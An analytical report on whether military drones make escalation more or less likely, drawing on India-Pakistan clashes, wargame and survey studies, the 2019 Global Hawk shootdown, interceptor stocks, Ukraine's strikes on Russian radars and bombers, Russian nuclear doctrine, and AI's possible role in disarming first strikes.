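The ceasefire held without a major breach for more than a year. In July 2026 troops fired for about two hours in the Rajouri sector of the Line of Control. Indian sources said the troops had stopped militants from crossing. Anastasia Kunitsyna's *Firefight on a section of the India-Pakistan line of control* (2026), a Russian report based on the Indian channel NDTV, described it as the first major violation since May 2025, after some smaller exchanges.

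Drones have remained a constant problem on the border. India's defence ministry counted 863 drone intrusions in 2025-26, according to Kashmir Life's *9 Drone Intrusions Reported Along Jammu Kashmir International Border in 2025-26*. Smugglers use drones to carry weapons and narcotics, especially into Punjab. Indian officials told Vicky Nanjappa, for *Pakistan ramps up drone activity along LoC amid growing pressure to infiltrate* (2026), that Pakistan was also using drones to watch Indian troops and help militants cross. Such frequent flights in ordinary times may make the first raid of a new conflict harder to recognize.

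An Indian drone attack wounded four Pakistani soldiers on 8 May 2025. By the next day, Pakistan's military had claimed 77 interceptions of Indian drones. In October 2026, Pakistan's foreign ministry accused India's defence minister of threatening military aggression and promised a forceful response to any attack, according to The Express Tribune's *Pakistan condemns Indian defence minister's remarks threatening military aggression* (2026). Weeks later, Pakistan's military declared that it could intercept any drone India sent.

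## Do drones make escalation more likely or less?

India and Pakistan both used drones in May 2025 as a step between artillery fire and missile strikes on air bases. Researchers disagree about whether having such a step makes a crisis safer. Some argue that governments will use force more often when no pilot can die, while others argue that they will retaliate less when they have lost only a machine. Both could be right, since drones could lead to more incidents but less retaliation after each one.

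### How drones could feed escalation

A leader who sends a crewed aircraft over disputed territory risks the pilot being killed, or captured and shown on television, and that risk stops some missions that would go ahead with a drone. If the drone then hits something or the rival shoots it down, the two governments have an incident they would otherwise have avoided. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR, 2023) suggests that armed drones may lower the political threshold for force by making it look less risky to the state using them. Drones reduce the risk to that state's crews but not the risk of retaliation, and a leader who confuses the two may start a larger conflict than they intended.

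Drone attacks are also easier to deny, since there is no airman to capture. If the attacker's public believes the denial, it sees the victim's retaliation as unprovoked aggression, as many Pakistanis saw India's in May 2025.

Drones are also hard to tell apart, because a radar operator often can't see whether a small drone carries a camera, a warhead or nothing. Commanders who assume the worst will respond to a scouting flight as if it were an attack, but assuming that drones are harmless lets through armed ones hidden among decoys. Better guidance and propulsion are also making one-way attack drones more like short-range missiles, according to SIPRI's *Proliferation and use of missiles and armed uncrewed aerial vehicles*.

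Large drone raids can lead to escalation more slowly, by using up the defender's interceptors. A defender who is running out may decide to destroy the drones before launch. That means attacking bases on the rival's territory, which may also house nuclear-capable aircraft or missiles.

### How drones could limit it

The opposing argument is that a country is less likely to escalate after losing a drone than after losing a crewed aircraft. The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg expects a country whose drone is shot down to show what he calls "remote-controlled restraint". In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), he argues that the loss is small, so the owner has less need to destroy the rival's air defences or prove its resolve. It also causes less anger, and angry people accept more risk. The owner may be able to keep the loss secret, which is much harder when a crew has been killed or captured.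 That secrecy can calm a crisis, although an attacker's secrecy can inflame one.

Russia's behaviour in 2015 fits this account. Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. But the jet was the second aircraft Russia had lost to Turkey in two months, so accumulated grievance may explain some of the difference in Russia's response.

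Drones also give leaders an option short of a crewed strike. Lin-Greenberg's 2025 book, *The Remote Revolution*, describes them as new rungs on the escalation ladder, according to MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*. A drone raid reduces violence if it replaces a crewed airstrike, but increases it if the leader would otherwise have only made a diplomatic protest.

A small step must also impress the rival, or the government that took it may feel obliged to take a larger one. Zegart (2020), in *Cheap fights, credible threats*, disputes strategists' long-held suspicion that threats are weak if they cost little to carry out. She surveyed 259 foreign military officers and found costly signals less credible than theorists had assumed. She argues that drones can coerce because their owner can keep up precise punishment for a long time. A drone campaign might be more persuasive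 for that reason, but it would also be harder for both sides to forget than a brief gesture.

### Wargames about a lost aircraft

Lin-Greenberg tested his argument with seven wargames. The 28 players had US military experience, and half had worked in air defence or drone operations. He assigned them at random to teams of three to five and gave each team 30 minutes to write a response plan for a senior commander.

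In the scenario, an American ally called Dakastan has a territorial dispute with its neighbour Katunia. A Katunian missile brings down an American reconnaissance aircraft flying over Dakastan, and the wreckage falls in Katunia. The teams' versions differed only in the aircraft and its occupants. Four teams read that it was an unarmed Predator drone, and the other three read that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people aboard had died.

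None of the four drone teams recommended a military strike, and all three crewed-aircraft teams did. Seven teams is a very small sample, but luck is an unlikely explanation. If the type of aircraft made no difference and three of the seven teams were going to recommend strikes anyway, the chance of randomly assigning exactly those three to the crewed group would be 1 in 35, because there are 35 ways to choose three teams from seven.

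The players' conversations fit the theory too. Members of teams that had lost a drone joked about sending Katunia a bill, and one team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator." Teams that had lost a crew talked about retaliation and bringing home the bodies, and two of them planned to send forces into Katunia to do it. They still tried to limit the damage. One team chose to hit a single missile site from inside Dakastan's airspace, and another picked hangars, hoping to kill few people.

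However, the two groups differed in both the type of aircraft lost and the number of deaths, because losing the crewed plane also meant losing four lives. To separate these effects, Lin-Greenberg surveyed 158 US military officers using scenarios in which the pilot of the crewed aircraft was killed, captured or rescued. The officers chose among five responses, from no action to a limited airstrike on the missile site. On average, they chose milder responses after losing a drone than after losing a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived.

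Restraint in the games also carried risks. The drone teams worried about American reputation more than Lin-Greenberg had expected. One team wanted fighter jets to escort later drone flights and threatened force if Katunia fired again. Another raised the alert level of American forces and sent a further reconnaissance mission. An escort puts pilots back within range of the missiles that hit the drone, and it is awkward to back down from a threat. Each game ended before Katunia could reply, so the players never had to deal with the consequences of these choices. In a separate wargame, Lin-Greenberg found that expecting a muted response can make players more willing to shoot down a rival's drones.

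In the scenario, the United States has nuclear weapons, but Lin-Greenberg does not describe Katunia as having them. If Katunia had them, fear of nuclear retaliation might have restrained the crewed-aircraft teams too, which would shrink the difference between them and the drone teams. The games also covered only the loss of an unarmed surveillance drone. They did not test how a government reacts when a rival's drone kills its soldiers, which is the more dangerous event in a crisis like the one of May 2025. The soldiers' families and government have no obvious reason to be less angry because the weapon had no pilot.

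### What surveys add

CNAS's *Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force* describes a larger experiment, run in 2016. The questions concerned an important territorial dispute with an unnamed country and did not mention nuclear weapons. Half the respondents read about drones and half about crewed aircraft. Among 259 Americans recruited online, 72 percent said they would shoot down a rival's drone over the disputed area, while 45 percent would shoot down a crewed aircraft. After losing a drone of their own, 23 percent said they would escalate by shooting down the next military aircraft the rival sent, with or without a pilot, compared with 64 percent after losing a crewed aircraft.

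These figures support both arguments. As a rough calculation, if the percentages were probabilities, a drone flight would lead to a shootdown and then escalation about 17 percent of the time (0.72 × 0.23), compared with about 29 percent for a crewed flight (0.45 × 0.64). Each drone flight would be less likely to lead to escalation, but a government that flew drones more than about 1.7 times as often as it would have flown crewed aircraft would get more escalation in total. That is a small increase for something as cheap as a drone. In a February 2026 talk covered in Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*, Lin-Greenberg accepted both effects, describing drones as bringing more frequent but generally less intense conflicts.

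A group of 656 respondents with more knowledge of military affairs, nearly half of whom had served, gave answers close to the American public's on escalation. The 263 Indian respondents were much more willing than the Americans to escalate after losing a drone, and their answers for drones and crewed aircraft did not differ to a statistically significant degree. CNAS suggests that the long dispute over Kashmir may explain this. The Indians were an online convenience sample, so they may not represent the country, let alone its government. Still, the respondents closest to a real dispute between nuclear-armed neighbours showed the least restraint after losing a drone.

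Later work also casts some doubt on the idea that drones make force more popular. *Comparative Public Attitudes about Drone Strikes* (Alparone and colleagues, 2025) reports survey experiments in Italy, Poland and Germany in which removing the physical risk to soldiers did not significantly change support for drone strikes compared with traditional military operations. In an American survey described on the academic blog Political Violence at a Glance, 25 percent of respondents preferred uncrewed airstrikes, while 50 percent supported both kinds. This general indifference did not hold in scenarios involving China, so the preference for drones may matter most against a strong, nuclear-armed opponent.

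But leaders, rather than voters, decide whether to use drones. Lin-Greenberg cites earlier studies in which US presidents and national security officials were also more willing to deploy drones than crewed aircraft. A leader may prefer a drone because it avoids the risk of a hostage crisis, even if the public hardly notices what kind of aircraft carried out a strike.

### Iran and the Global Hawk

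On 20 June 2019, Iran shot down an American RQ-4 Global Hawk over or near the Strait of Hormuz. The aircraft, a large surveillance drone, cost about $130 million. The United States said it had been in international airspace, while Iran said it had entered Iranian airspace. President Donald Trump ordered strikes on Iranian radar and missile batteries, then called them off.

Trump said he stopped the attack ten minutes before it was due because a general told him 150 people would die, which he thought disproportionate to the loss of an uncrewed drone. He had already said that a person on board would have made "a big, big difference". Both remarks directly express the argument that losing a drone prompts less retaliation than losing a crewed aircraft. The United States responded with sanctions and, as Lin-Greenberg notes, a cyberattack.

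But the restraint came late, and statements collected by the United States Institute of Peace (USIP) differ on how late. A senior official said that planes were already in the air, while Trump told NBC two days later that they were not and that he had not given final approval. On either account, the United States came close to killing many people over the loss of a drone.

Iran's account supports the other argument. General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the Revolutionary Guards' aerospace force, said Iran had spared a crewed American P-8 patrol plane flying nearby. *Iran Chose To Take Out Drone Instead of Manned Navy Jet* (2019) quotes him as saying that "our aim was to warn" American forces. If so, Iran fired at the drone partly because nobody was aboard. His account is self-serving, and some of it is doubtful. He said the P-8 carried 35 people, but Browne and Bozorgmehr (2019), in *Iran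 said it could have shot down a US plane*, report that the normal crew is nine. An American official confirmed to them that a P-8 had been in the area, in international airspace.

The Global Hawk was also the third American drone to come under fire that month. Houthi forces in Yemen had shot down an MQ-9 Reaper on 6 June, with Iranian help according to Washington, and Iran had fired at another Reaper on 13 June and missed. Lin-Greenberg warns that repeated attacks on drones may eventually bring a harsher response, and these three attacks nearly did.

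Trump had other reasons not to strike Iran in 2019. He said he wanted to end long wars, and he suspected that someone "loose and stupid" had fired without proper authority. Iran also had no nuclear weapons, so he could weigh his options without fear of a nuclear reply. Losing a crew does not always lead to strikes either. When North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane in 1969, killing 31 people, the United States mobilized a large force but did not attack.

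### How quickly can raids empty an arsenal?

The argument about interceptors depends on quantities, some of which can be estimated from the American war against Iran in 2026. Analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) estimated that the United States had 759 to 827 interceptors left for the Patriot, an air-defence system that can stop ballistic missiles. That was about a third of its pre-war stock (Stars and Stripes, 2026). Small Wars Journal prices the most advanced type at $3.9 million. The Economist's *What happens when interceptor missiles run out?* (2026) puts Iran's Shahed attack drones at roughly a hundredth of the price of such missiles, or about $40,000 each.

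Suppose an attacker sends 100 such drones a night, at a cost of about $4 million, against a defender that has 800 Patriot missiles and fires two at every drone that gets past its guns, jammers and cheaper missiles.

| Drones that get past cheaper defences | Patriots fired per night | Cost of those Patriots | Nights until 800 are gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | $780 million | 4 |
| 25 | 50 | $195 million | 16 |
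| 10 | 20 | $78 million | 40 |

The raid size and the two-shot rule are assumptions, but the middle row is close to a rate of fire that armed forces have sustained. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Scaling Patriot Production* (2026) reports that the United States and its partners fired at least 1,700 Patriots in five weeks, or about 49 a day. Factories make 600 a year, which is fewer than two a day, and even the planned increase to 2,000 a year by 2030 would bring that to only five or six.

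However, much of that wartime use was against ballistic missiles, so cheap drones alone don't explain the depleted stocks. Myre and Bowman (2026) explain in *The soaring demand for Patriot missiles, from the Middle East to Ukraine* that Patriots are needed against ballistic missiles, which Russia and Iran fire far faster than manufacturers can build the interceptors. Drones add to the shortage mainly when cheaper defences fail. In the table, stopping 90 out of 100 drones by other means makes the Patriots last ten times as long. According to Axios' *Iran war drives multi-year missile defense gap* (2026), American officials have long seen the need to shift to cheaper weapons where they can.

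A defender running low on interceptors can save them for the most valuable targets and let other places be hit. CSIS's *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* says the United States and its partners may have to take more of these risks. A defender can also bring in interceptors from another region, which leaves that region less protected. In August 2026, PBS News' *U.S. Patriot missile stocks in Europe 'beyond critical' due to Iran war* reported officials' concern that the shortage had left NATO countries vulnerable to Russia. The remaining choices are to seek a ceasefire or attack the launch sites.

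*Cost Asymmetry And Escalation Dynamics* (Dar, 2026) argues that falling stocks of munitions force a defender to choose between accepting risk and escalating. Dar's framework, the Escalation Cost Curve, is intended mainly for long conventional wars. The pressure he describes is real, but a shortage can also make a government more cautious. The Economist argues that depleted American stocks help explain why Trump repeatedly backed away from threats to resume the war with Iran. India and Pakistan fought for only four days in 2025, and India said it struck air bases because the drone attacks kept coming, not because it was short of interceptors.

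### What autonomy adds

The Predator and the Global Hawk have human pilots on the ground, so the evidence about losing them is a poor guide to drones that choose their own targets. The operator of a remotely piloted drone can call off an attack until shortly before impact. If the defender jams the radio link, the drone usually can't complete an attack that needs a pilot's guidance. A drone that can find its target without the link may carry on, and the government that launched it then can't recall it. If the two sides agree to a ceasefire while such drones are in the air, a drone may still strike after the ceasefire takes effect. Cruise missiles and drones on fixed routes can cause the same problem, but they fly to places that someone picked before launch, whereas a drone that searches for its own targets may hit something its commander never considered.

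Autonomy also lets one person control more drones. When every drone needs a pilot, the number of trained pilots limits the size of a raid. Software removes much of that limit but leaves the supervisor with less time for each decision. Checking 30 drones in ten minutes allows 20 seconds for each. A mistaken instruction or a software fault may affect the whole group at once, and the victim will probably see 30 simultaneous hits as a planned attack.

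Errors that no commander ordered can cause accidental escalation. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) observes that past accidents have often raised tension without leading to escalation, but the mistaken bombing of London in 1940 led to a reprisal against Berlin. In 2019, doubt about who had authorized the Iranian missile gave Trump a reason for restraint. Similarly, a government whose autonomous drone hit the wrong target could blame the software, and its rival might accept that and hold back. But autonomy may also make accidents harder to explain, because after a few such explanations the rival may stop believing them, even when they are true.

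There is little direct evidence on how autonomous weapons affect escalation. RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes a wargame in which the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. To signal resolve, players also changed how much autonomy their systems had, which would make an unplanned attack more likely just as tension was rising. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), Altmann and Sauer draw on Cold War lessons and experience with remotely controlled systems to argue that autonomous weapons are bound to set off an arms race and make crises less stable. A more recent study from the research organization CNA reached a similar conclusion but was also largely conceptual, according to The Forge, an Australian military journal. Nobody has yet repeated Lin-Greenberg's comparison using an autonomous drone that attacks the wrong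 target.

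## What follows when drones strike nuclear bombers and warning radars?

A drone strike on a nuclear bomber or a radar built to detect nuclear missiles is harder for a government to ignore than the loss of a drone. Ukraine has hit Russian bombers since 2022 and struck two warning-radar sites in 2024. Strategists had warned for years that conventional attacks on such targets could start a nuclear war. Russia has not responded with nuclear weapons, and analysts disagree about what that proves.

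### How a conventional attack can look like a nuclear one

The warnings rest on entanglement, which takes several forms. Acton, Li and Zhao (2018), in *Reducing the Risks From Nuclear Entanglement*, give the example of Russia's dual-capable bombers, which share bases with other aircraft. American early-warning satellites can detect a nuclear attack, but they also alert defences against conventional missiles. An enemy fighting a conventional war therefore has good reasons to strike systems that the victim would need in a nuclear war. Acton (2019), in *For Better or for Worse*, calls such strikes "incidental attacks".

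In *Escalation Through Entanglement* (2018), the nuclear policy expert James Acton argued that such an attack could lead to nuclear war in three ways. The oldest is crisis instability, in which the victim fears for its nuclear weapons. Russia, for example, also uses its warning radars to track objects in space. In a war, the United States might bomb one of these radars to protect its satellites. Russian commanders would see a gap in their coverage and could not rule out an imminent nuclear missile attack through it. They might send mobile missiles out of their bases, put bombers on alert or make threats. Washington could mistake these precautions for preparations to strike first. In an extreme case, Russia might fire a few nuclear weapons to frighten the United States into stopping.

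Acton calls another route to escalation "misinterpreted warning": the victim is confident that its arsenal would survive but wrongly concludes that a nuclear attack is coming. For example, China might destroy American early-warning satellites to help its conventional missiles get past American defences, and Washington might assume that nuclear missiles would follow.

Acton's other route involves what he calls the damage-limitation window. If a war turned nuclear, the United States would try to destroy as many enemy weapons as possible before they could be launched, and it would need satellites and other sensors to find them. Losing those sensors could persuade American leaders to act at once, before the option disappeared. In a preface added later, Acton says he does not expect such an operation to work against Russia or China, but he worries that leaders may not understand how badly it would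 fail.

In all these cases, the victim has to guess the attacker's purpose from the damage. In *Entanglement*, the Russian experts Arbatov, Dvorkin and Topychkanov warned that even a local non-nuclear conflict might escalate this way. In their view, Russian politicians and officers underestimated the danger because they believed escalation would be deliberate.

### The radar attacks of May 2024

On 22 May 2024 Ukrainian drones attacked the early-warning site at Armavir in southern Russia and damaged at least one of its two radars. Within days, drones reached a radar at Orsk, near Kazakhstan, about 1,500 kilometres from Ukrainian-held territory. Satellite images showed signs of fire around the Orsk site but no damage to the radar. *Ukraine Strikes Russian Early-Warning Radars* (Liang, 2024) reports that the United States officially told Ukraine of its concern. American officials feared that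 Russia would see the strikes as an attempt to weaken its ability to detect a nuclear attack.

Unnamed Ukrainian officials said the radars were monitoring Ukrainian forces, drones and missiles. According to Acton, the curvature of the earth means that the Armavir radar could help detect Ukrainian ballistic missiles only if they were aimed at a narrow part of southern Ukraine that includes Crimea. It could detect drones or aircraft only in unlikely circumstances. Ukraine had some reason to care about that area, because it had begun firing American ATACMS ballistic missiles at Crimea in April. The officials' explanation is much weaker for the Orsk radar, which faces the Middle East and western China.

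Orsk was therefore the easier attack to misread, but Russia's public reaction was mainly verbal. Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov warned of an "asymmetrical response" and accused the United States of failing to restrain Ukraine. The damage was also limited, because both sites face south, while missiles from silos in the United States would approach over the Arctic.

### Operation Spiderweb

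On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's Security Service, the SBU, launched 117 small first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers using video from an onboard camera, from cargo trucks near Russian air bases. The SBU had planned the attack for more than 18 months and had smuggled the drones into Russia. CSIS's *Ukraine's Drone Swarms Are Destroying Russian Nuclear Bombers* lists four targets: Dyagilevo and Ivanovo in western Russia, Olenya in the Arctic, and Belaya in Siberia. According to TASS's *Kiev stages attacks on airfields in five Russian regions*, Russia's Defence Ministry reported a fifth attack, in the Amur region near China, and said it had repelled the attacks there and at Dyagilevo and Ivanovo.

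The bombers were parked in the open. Starchak (2025), in *Ukraine's Drone Attack on Russia's Strategic Aviation Has Broader Implications*, explains that only four Russian airfields suited the permanent basing of heavy bombers. Earlier drone attacks on one of them, Engels, had led commanders to move some aircraft to Belaya and Olenya, where the SBU then attacked them. Russia had built no shelters, although the New START treaty allowed hangars as long as they did not hinder monitoring. Starchak attributes the lack of shelters to bureaucracy, the time it takes to get aircraft out of a hangar, and an old assumption that fear of nuclear retaliation would stop anyone from attacking nuclear bombers.

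Estimates of the damage vary widely:

| Who counted | Aircraft hit or damaged | Aircraft destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| SBU and President Zelensky | 41 | About half of them |
| Senior NATO official | 40 | 10 to 30 |
| US officials | Up to 20 | About 10 |
| Federation of American Scientists | 12 bombers | 11 of the 12 |
| Russian Defence Ministry | "Several" caught fire | No figure |

Meduza (2025) reported the Ukrainian and NATO figures, and Reuters reported the American ones in *Exclusive-Ukraine hit fewer Russian planes than it estimated, US officials say* (2025). In *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, the federation's researchers Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) used satellite images to identify seven destroyed Tu-95 heavy bombers and four destroyed Tu-22M3 medium-range bombers. *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks* (Liang, 2025) gives the same count, plus a cargo plane. Liang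 found no evidence that Ukraine had destroyed any Tu-160s, Russia's most modern heavy bombers.

The most reliable figure is eleven destroyed bombers, because anyone can check it against images of the wrecks. The number of damaged aircraft is much less certain, since satellite images may miss small holes in a wing and a drone that explodes on contact cannot film the damage it causes. Zelensky said the attack had damaged or destroyed 34 percent of Russia's cruise-missile bombers. CSIS put the whole fleet at 126, so his figure roughly fits only if all 41 aircraft were bombers. The eleven confirmed losses are about 9 percent of that fleet.

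### Pilots and software

People did most of the flying in this attack, as far as anyone outside Ukraine can tell. According to Janes, the defence intelligence company, the control software could fly a drone to preset waypoints without a pilot. Operators, possibly in Ukraine, then probably took manual control to steer it into an aircraft. The SBU said that some drones lost their signal on the way and switched to AI to continue along a planned route. Firstpost's *Ukraine releases new footage of daring AI drone strikes* (2025) quotes the SBU as describing a mixture of AI algorithms and "manual operator intervention".

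CSIS went further in the first days after the attack, writing that drones had independently found and struck their targets using AI trained to recognize Russian aircraft. This may be true of the drones that lost contact, but the SBU has not said how many lost contact or whether any of them destroyed a bomber. Spiderweb is therefore poor evidence about AI, though it is good evidence about cheap drones and covert launches.

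### What Russia changed in its nuclear doctrine

Russia had revised its published nuclear doctrine six months before Spiderweb. The new text, the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024), bears the date 19 November 2024. Russia Matters' *New Principles of Russia's Nuclear Deterrence Liberalize Conditions for Use, Unsurprisingly* (2024) sets it beside the 2020 edition. The main differences for drones and conventional attacks are these:

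| Subject | 2020 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Mass air attack | No such condition | Reliable data on a "massive launch (take-off) of air and space attack means" that cross Russia's border |
| Conventional aggression | The "very existence of the state is in jeopardy" | A "critical threat" to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus |
| Attack on sites needed for nuclear retaliation | Included | Included, almost unchanged |
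| Non-nuclear attacker with support from a nuclear state | Not covered | A joint attack by both |

The condition on mass air attack is entirely new. It covers strategic and tactical aircraft, cruise missiles, hypersonic vehicles and "unmanned" vehicles, which include drones. The text gives no number for what counts as "massive", and one of the principles of deterrence it lists is uncertainty about when Russia might use nuclear weapons.

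The new condition, read literally, did not apply to Spiderweb, because it requires the drones to cross the state border after launch and the SBU launched them from inside Russia. CSIS argues that the attack met the older condition about sites needed for nuclear retaliation. That is debatable, because the damage would have to disrupt Russia's nuclear response, and the loss of eleven bombers hardly does that. Ukraine's 2024 attacks on the radars fit the older condition better. It was already in place then, and Russia did not act on it.

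The conditions in Russia's doctrine "enable the possibility" of nuclear use but do not require it, and the president decides. When the text came out, Hans Kristensen remarked that Russia could have published a single page saying the president may authorize nuclear use whenever he thinks it necessary. Russia may also consider nuclear use in circumstances its doctrine does not list. According to Russia Matters, Putin reportedly considered using nuclear weapons against Ukraine's counteroffensive in late 2022, and American intelligence put the chance at 50 percent, although no published Russian doctrine then provided for such use.

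### What Russia did

Russia's public response to Spiderweb was subdued. On 4 June Ryabkov urged the United States and Britain to stop further escalation, and Putin told Trump that he would respond. Meduza reports that American officials expected "significant retaliation", meaning drones, attacks on the power grid or more ballistic missiles. On the night of 6 June Russia fired missiles and drones at Ukraine, and Russia's Defence Ministry called this a response to "terrorist acts", according to NikVesti (2025), a Ukrainian news site. How much Spiderweb changed is hard to tell, because Russia had sent 472 drones at Ukraine the night before it, a record at the time. CSIS saw no public sign that Russia had altered its nuclear posture.

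Russia has reacted more sharply to strikes in which it sees Western involvement. It published its new nuclear doctrine on the day Ukraine first fired American ATACMS missiles into Russia. Soon afterwards it launched a dual-capable intermediate-range missile at Ukraine. CSIS interprets the launch as a nuclear signal to Ukraine and its backers. By contrast, when Ukraine used its own drones to destroy Tu-22M3 bombers in 2023, Moscow issued only routine statements.

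The clearest change after Spiderweb was where Russia keeps its bombers. Kristensen and colleagues found most of the Tu-95s at Ukrainka, in the Far East, and the Tu-160s scattered among several bases. Acton and colleagues had warned that an opponent could mistake protective moves for preparations to attack. Nobody seems to have made that mistake, perhaps because flying bombers away from a war zone looks nothing like going on alert. The drawback is that most of the Tu-95s are now on one airfield, which is also one of two bases where Kristensen and colleagues think Russia may store nuclear weapons for its bombers.

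Ukraine has kept attacking the other base, Engels. *Russie : l'Ukraine frappe un aérodrome militaire et endommage un bombardier nucléaire* (Noude, 2026) reports that the SBU hit a Tu-95 there in August 2026 and that Zelensky described the strike as a reply to Russian bombing. In September, *Ukraine Knocks Out Two of Russia's Irreplaceable Tu-95 Strategic Bombers*, from the Ukrainian state-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, reported that Ukraine had put two Tu-95s out of action in six weeks. An analyst cited in *Ukrajina polako sakati nezamjenjive ruske bombardere* (Vidović, 2026) blamed air defences stretched across the whole country rather than a particular weakness at Engels.

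In November 2026 Ukraine said it had hit five aircraft at Savasleyka, a Russian air base. The base is used by MiG-31s that carry the Kinzhal, a ballistic missile that can carry a nuclear or conventional warhead. Ukraine did not name the weapon it used, so this may not have been a drone strike. Moscow had not commented when Cole reported the strike in *Map Shows Long Range Ukraine Strike That Damaged Five Jets*. None of the 2026 strikes led to a nuclear response.

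### What does Russia's restraint show?

Mark Massa of the Atlantic Council concluded within days of Spiderweb that analysts exaggerate the risk. He calls it "empirically unsupported" to think that a state will feel overwhelming pressure to use its nuclear forces when they come under conventional attack. The Ukrainian strikes showed that escalation is not automatic. But Acton wrote about pressures and misreadings that could lead to nuclear use, and these can be a serious danger even if they usually don't lead to it.

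The record of past strikes is too short to measure a small risk of nuclear escalation. By a rough count, Ukraine has struck nuclear-capable aircraft or warning sites ten times since December 2022. If each strike had carried a 2 percent chance of a nuclear response, the chance of seeing no such response would still have been about 82 percent (0.98 to the tenth power). Almost everyone would then conclude that such strikes were safe, although a 2 percent risk of nuclear use is enormous. At 95 percent confidence, ten strikes without a nuclear response rule out only a risk above about 26 percent per strike. Even this calculation assumes that the strikes are alike and independent. They aren't, because the same few people in Moscow decide each time, and they may grow used to the attacks or lose patience with them.

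Others, including Fabian Hoffmann in *Did Ukraine Undermine Russia's Strategic Deterrent?* (Missile Matters, 2025), think the strikes prove little because bombers matter least to Russia's ability to retaliate. Hoffmann doubts that Russia expects its bombers to survive a nuclear war, since its second-strike capability depends on submarines and mobile missiles. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Russia has 1,796 deployed strategic warheads, about 200 of them at bomber bases. If Russia lost every bomber, it would still have almost 1,600 warheads on missiles. The bombers do not normally carry nuclear weapons, so Spiderweb destroyed aircraft but probably no warheads.

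Starchak adds that Russia itself turned these aircraft into conventional weapons by using them to fire cruise missiles, first in Syria and then at Ukraine. This gave Ukraine an obvious reason to destroy them, whereas Acton's mechanisms depend on the victim being unsure of the attacker's purpose. Hoffmann thinks Russia would have seen an attack on a missile submarine in port very differently.

But the unimportance of bombers can't explain why Russia also held back after the attacks on its radars. Warning radars matter a great deal to a country that keeps missiles in silos ready to launch on warning, and the attack on Orsk had no obvious conventional purpose. A better explanation is that Ukraine has no nuclear weapons to send through a gap in radar coverage. To fear a nuclear attack, Russia had to believe that the United States had arranged the strikes and was about to follow them up. Dmitry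 Rogozin, a Russian senator, publicly suggested that Washington might have directed them, but within days the press reported that Washington had complained to Kyiv about them. If the United States had damaged the same radar during a war with Russia, Moscow would have had no such reassurance.

The way the SBU launched Spiderweb could make that problem worse. The SBU claimed the attack straight away, but Starchak asks how a victim would identify the attacker if nobody did. Small drones launched from an unmarked truck beside a bomber base could belong to almost anyone, but in a crisis between two nuclear-armed states, each would see the other as the obvious suspect.

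Foreign Affairs' *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* argues that deterrence itself is failing. Moscow had long insisted that a conventional attack on its strategic forces could bring a nuclear response, and Ukraine attacked anyway. The threat failed to protect the bombers, but Ukraine had less to lose by ignoring it than almost any other state would, because Russia was already bombing its cities and occupying part of its territory. Kristensen and colleagues think Russia's nuclear signals are meant mainly to keep the United States and NATO from intervening militarily in Ukraine, and Spiderweb is not evidence that the signals have failed to do that.

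The belief that nuclear status protects every part of a nuclear force has weakened. Russian planners relied on that belief when they left their bombers in the open. Losing it may make Russia more dangerous in some ways, because a government whose warnings are ignored may look for a more violent way to make the next one believed. Starchak also expects that Russia might make up for lost bombers by adding to its other nuclear forces, and no treaty now lets outsiders check whether it has.

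Massa also suggests that drones might help the United States threaten China's growing nuclear arsenal and so reduce its need for more nuclear weapons of its own. But it would be far harder for China to hold back after such an attack than it has been for Russia after Ukraine's, because the United States could follow up with nuclear weapons and openly plans to destroy its enemy's missiles if a war turns nuclear.

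## Could AI make a disarming first strike possible?

Operation Spiderweb destroyed eleven Russian bombers but left almost all of Russia's nuclear weapons intact. A disarming first strike would have to destroy nearly the whole arsenal before anyone could fire back. The attacker would need to find every mobile launcher, submarine, silo and command post, tell each one apart from its surroundings, and track it until a weapon arrived. Most strategists have long thought this impossible against a large arsenal, but some now think AI could change that.

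The argument that technology is making disarming strikes more feasible predates today's AI. States protect nuclear weapons mainly by hardening (such as putting missiles in concrete silos) and concealment (such as keeping them on the move). *The New Era of Counterforce* (Lieber and Press, 2017) argues that more accurate weapons have undercut hardening and that better remote sensing has undercut concealment. It advises the United States to strengthen its ability to destroy enemy nuclear forces and to avoid cutting its own arsenal. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) warns that a large lead in AI could let one power disarm another.

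Glaser (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion in *The end of MAD?*, which draws on a set of articles about small satellites, machine learning, cyber weapons and quantum technologies. Under mutual assured destruction (MAD), each side can destroy the other's society even after absorbing a first strike. Glaser calls American prospects for a damage-limitation capability "poor and declining". Limiting damage is easier than preventing retaliation altogether.

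### How many weapons would survive?

Suppose a country has 50 mobile launchers and an attacker has a 90 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. On average, five launchers survive, and the chance that none survives is 0.9 to the power 50, or about 0.5 percent. In general, with *n* launchers and a probability *p* of destroying each, *n*(1 − *p*) survive on average and the chance of destroying them all is *p* to the power *n*.

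| Launchers | Chance of destroying each | Average number surviving | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 1 | 35% |
| 10 | 98% | 0.2 | 82% |
| 50 | 90% | 5 | 0.5% |
| 50 | 98% | 1 | 36% |
| 200 | 98% | 4 | 2% |

An attacker needs a 98 percent chance of destroying each launcher to have about the same odds of destroying all 50 as a 90 percent chance would give against ten. Even then, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one launcher survives, and its missile may carry several warheads.

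Each of these percentages is the product of the success rates of several steps. If finding, identifying, tracking and destroying a launcher each work 90 percent of the time, the attacker destroys 66 percent of launchers, and about 17 of the 50 survive. If AI then made identification perfect but improved nothing else, about 14 would still survive. To destroy 98 percent of launchers, the attacker would need each step to work about 99.5 percent of the time.

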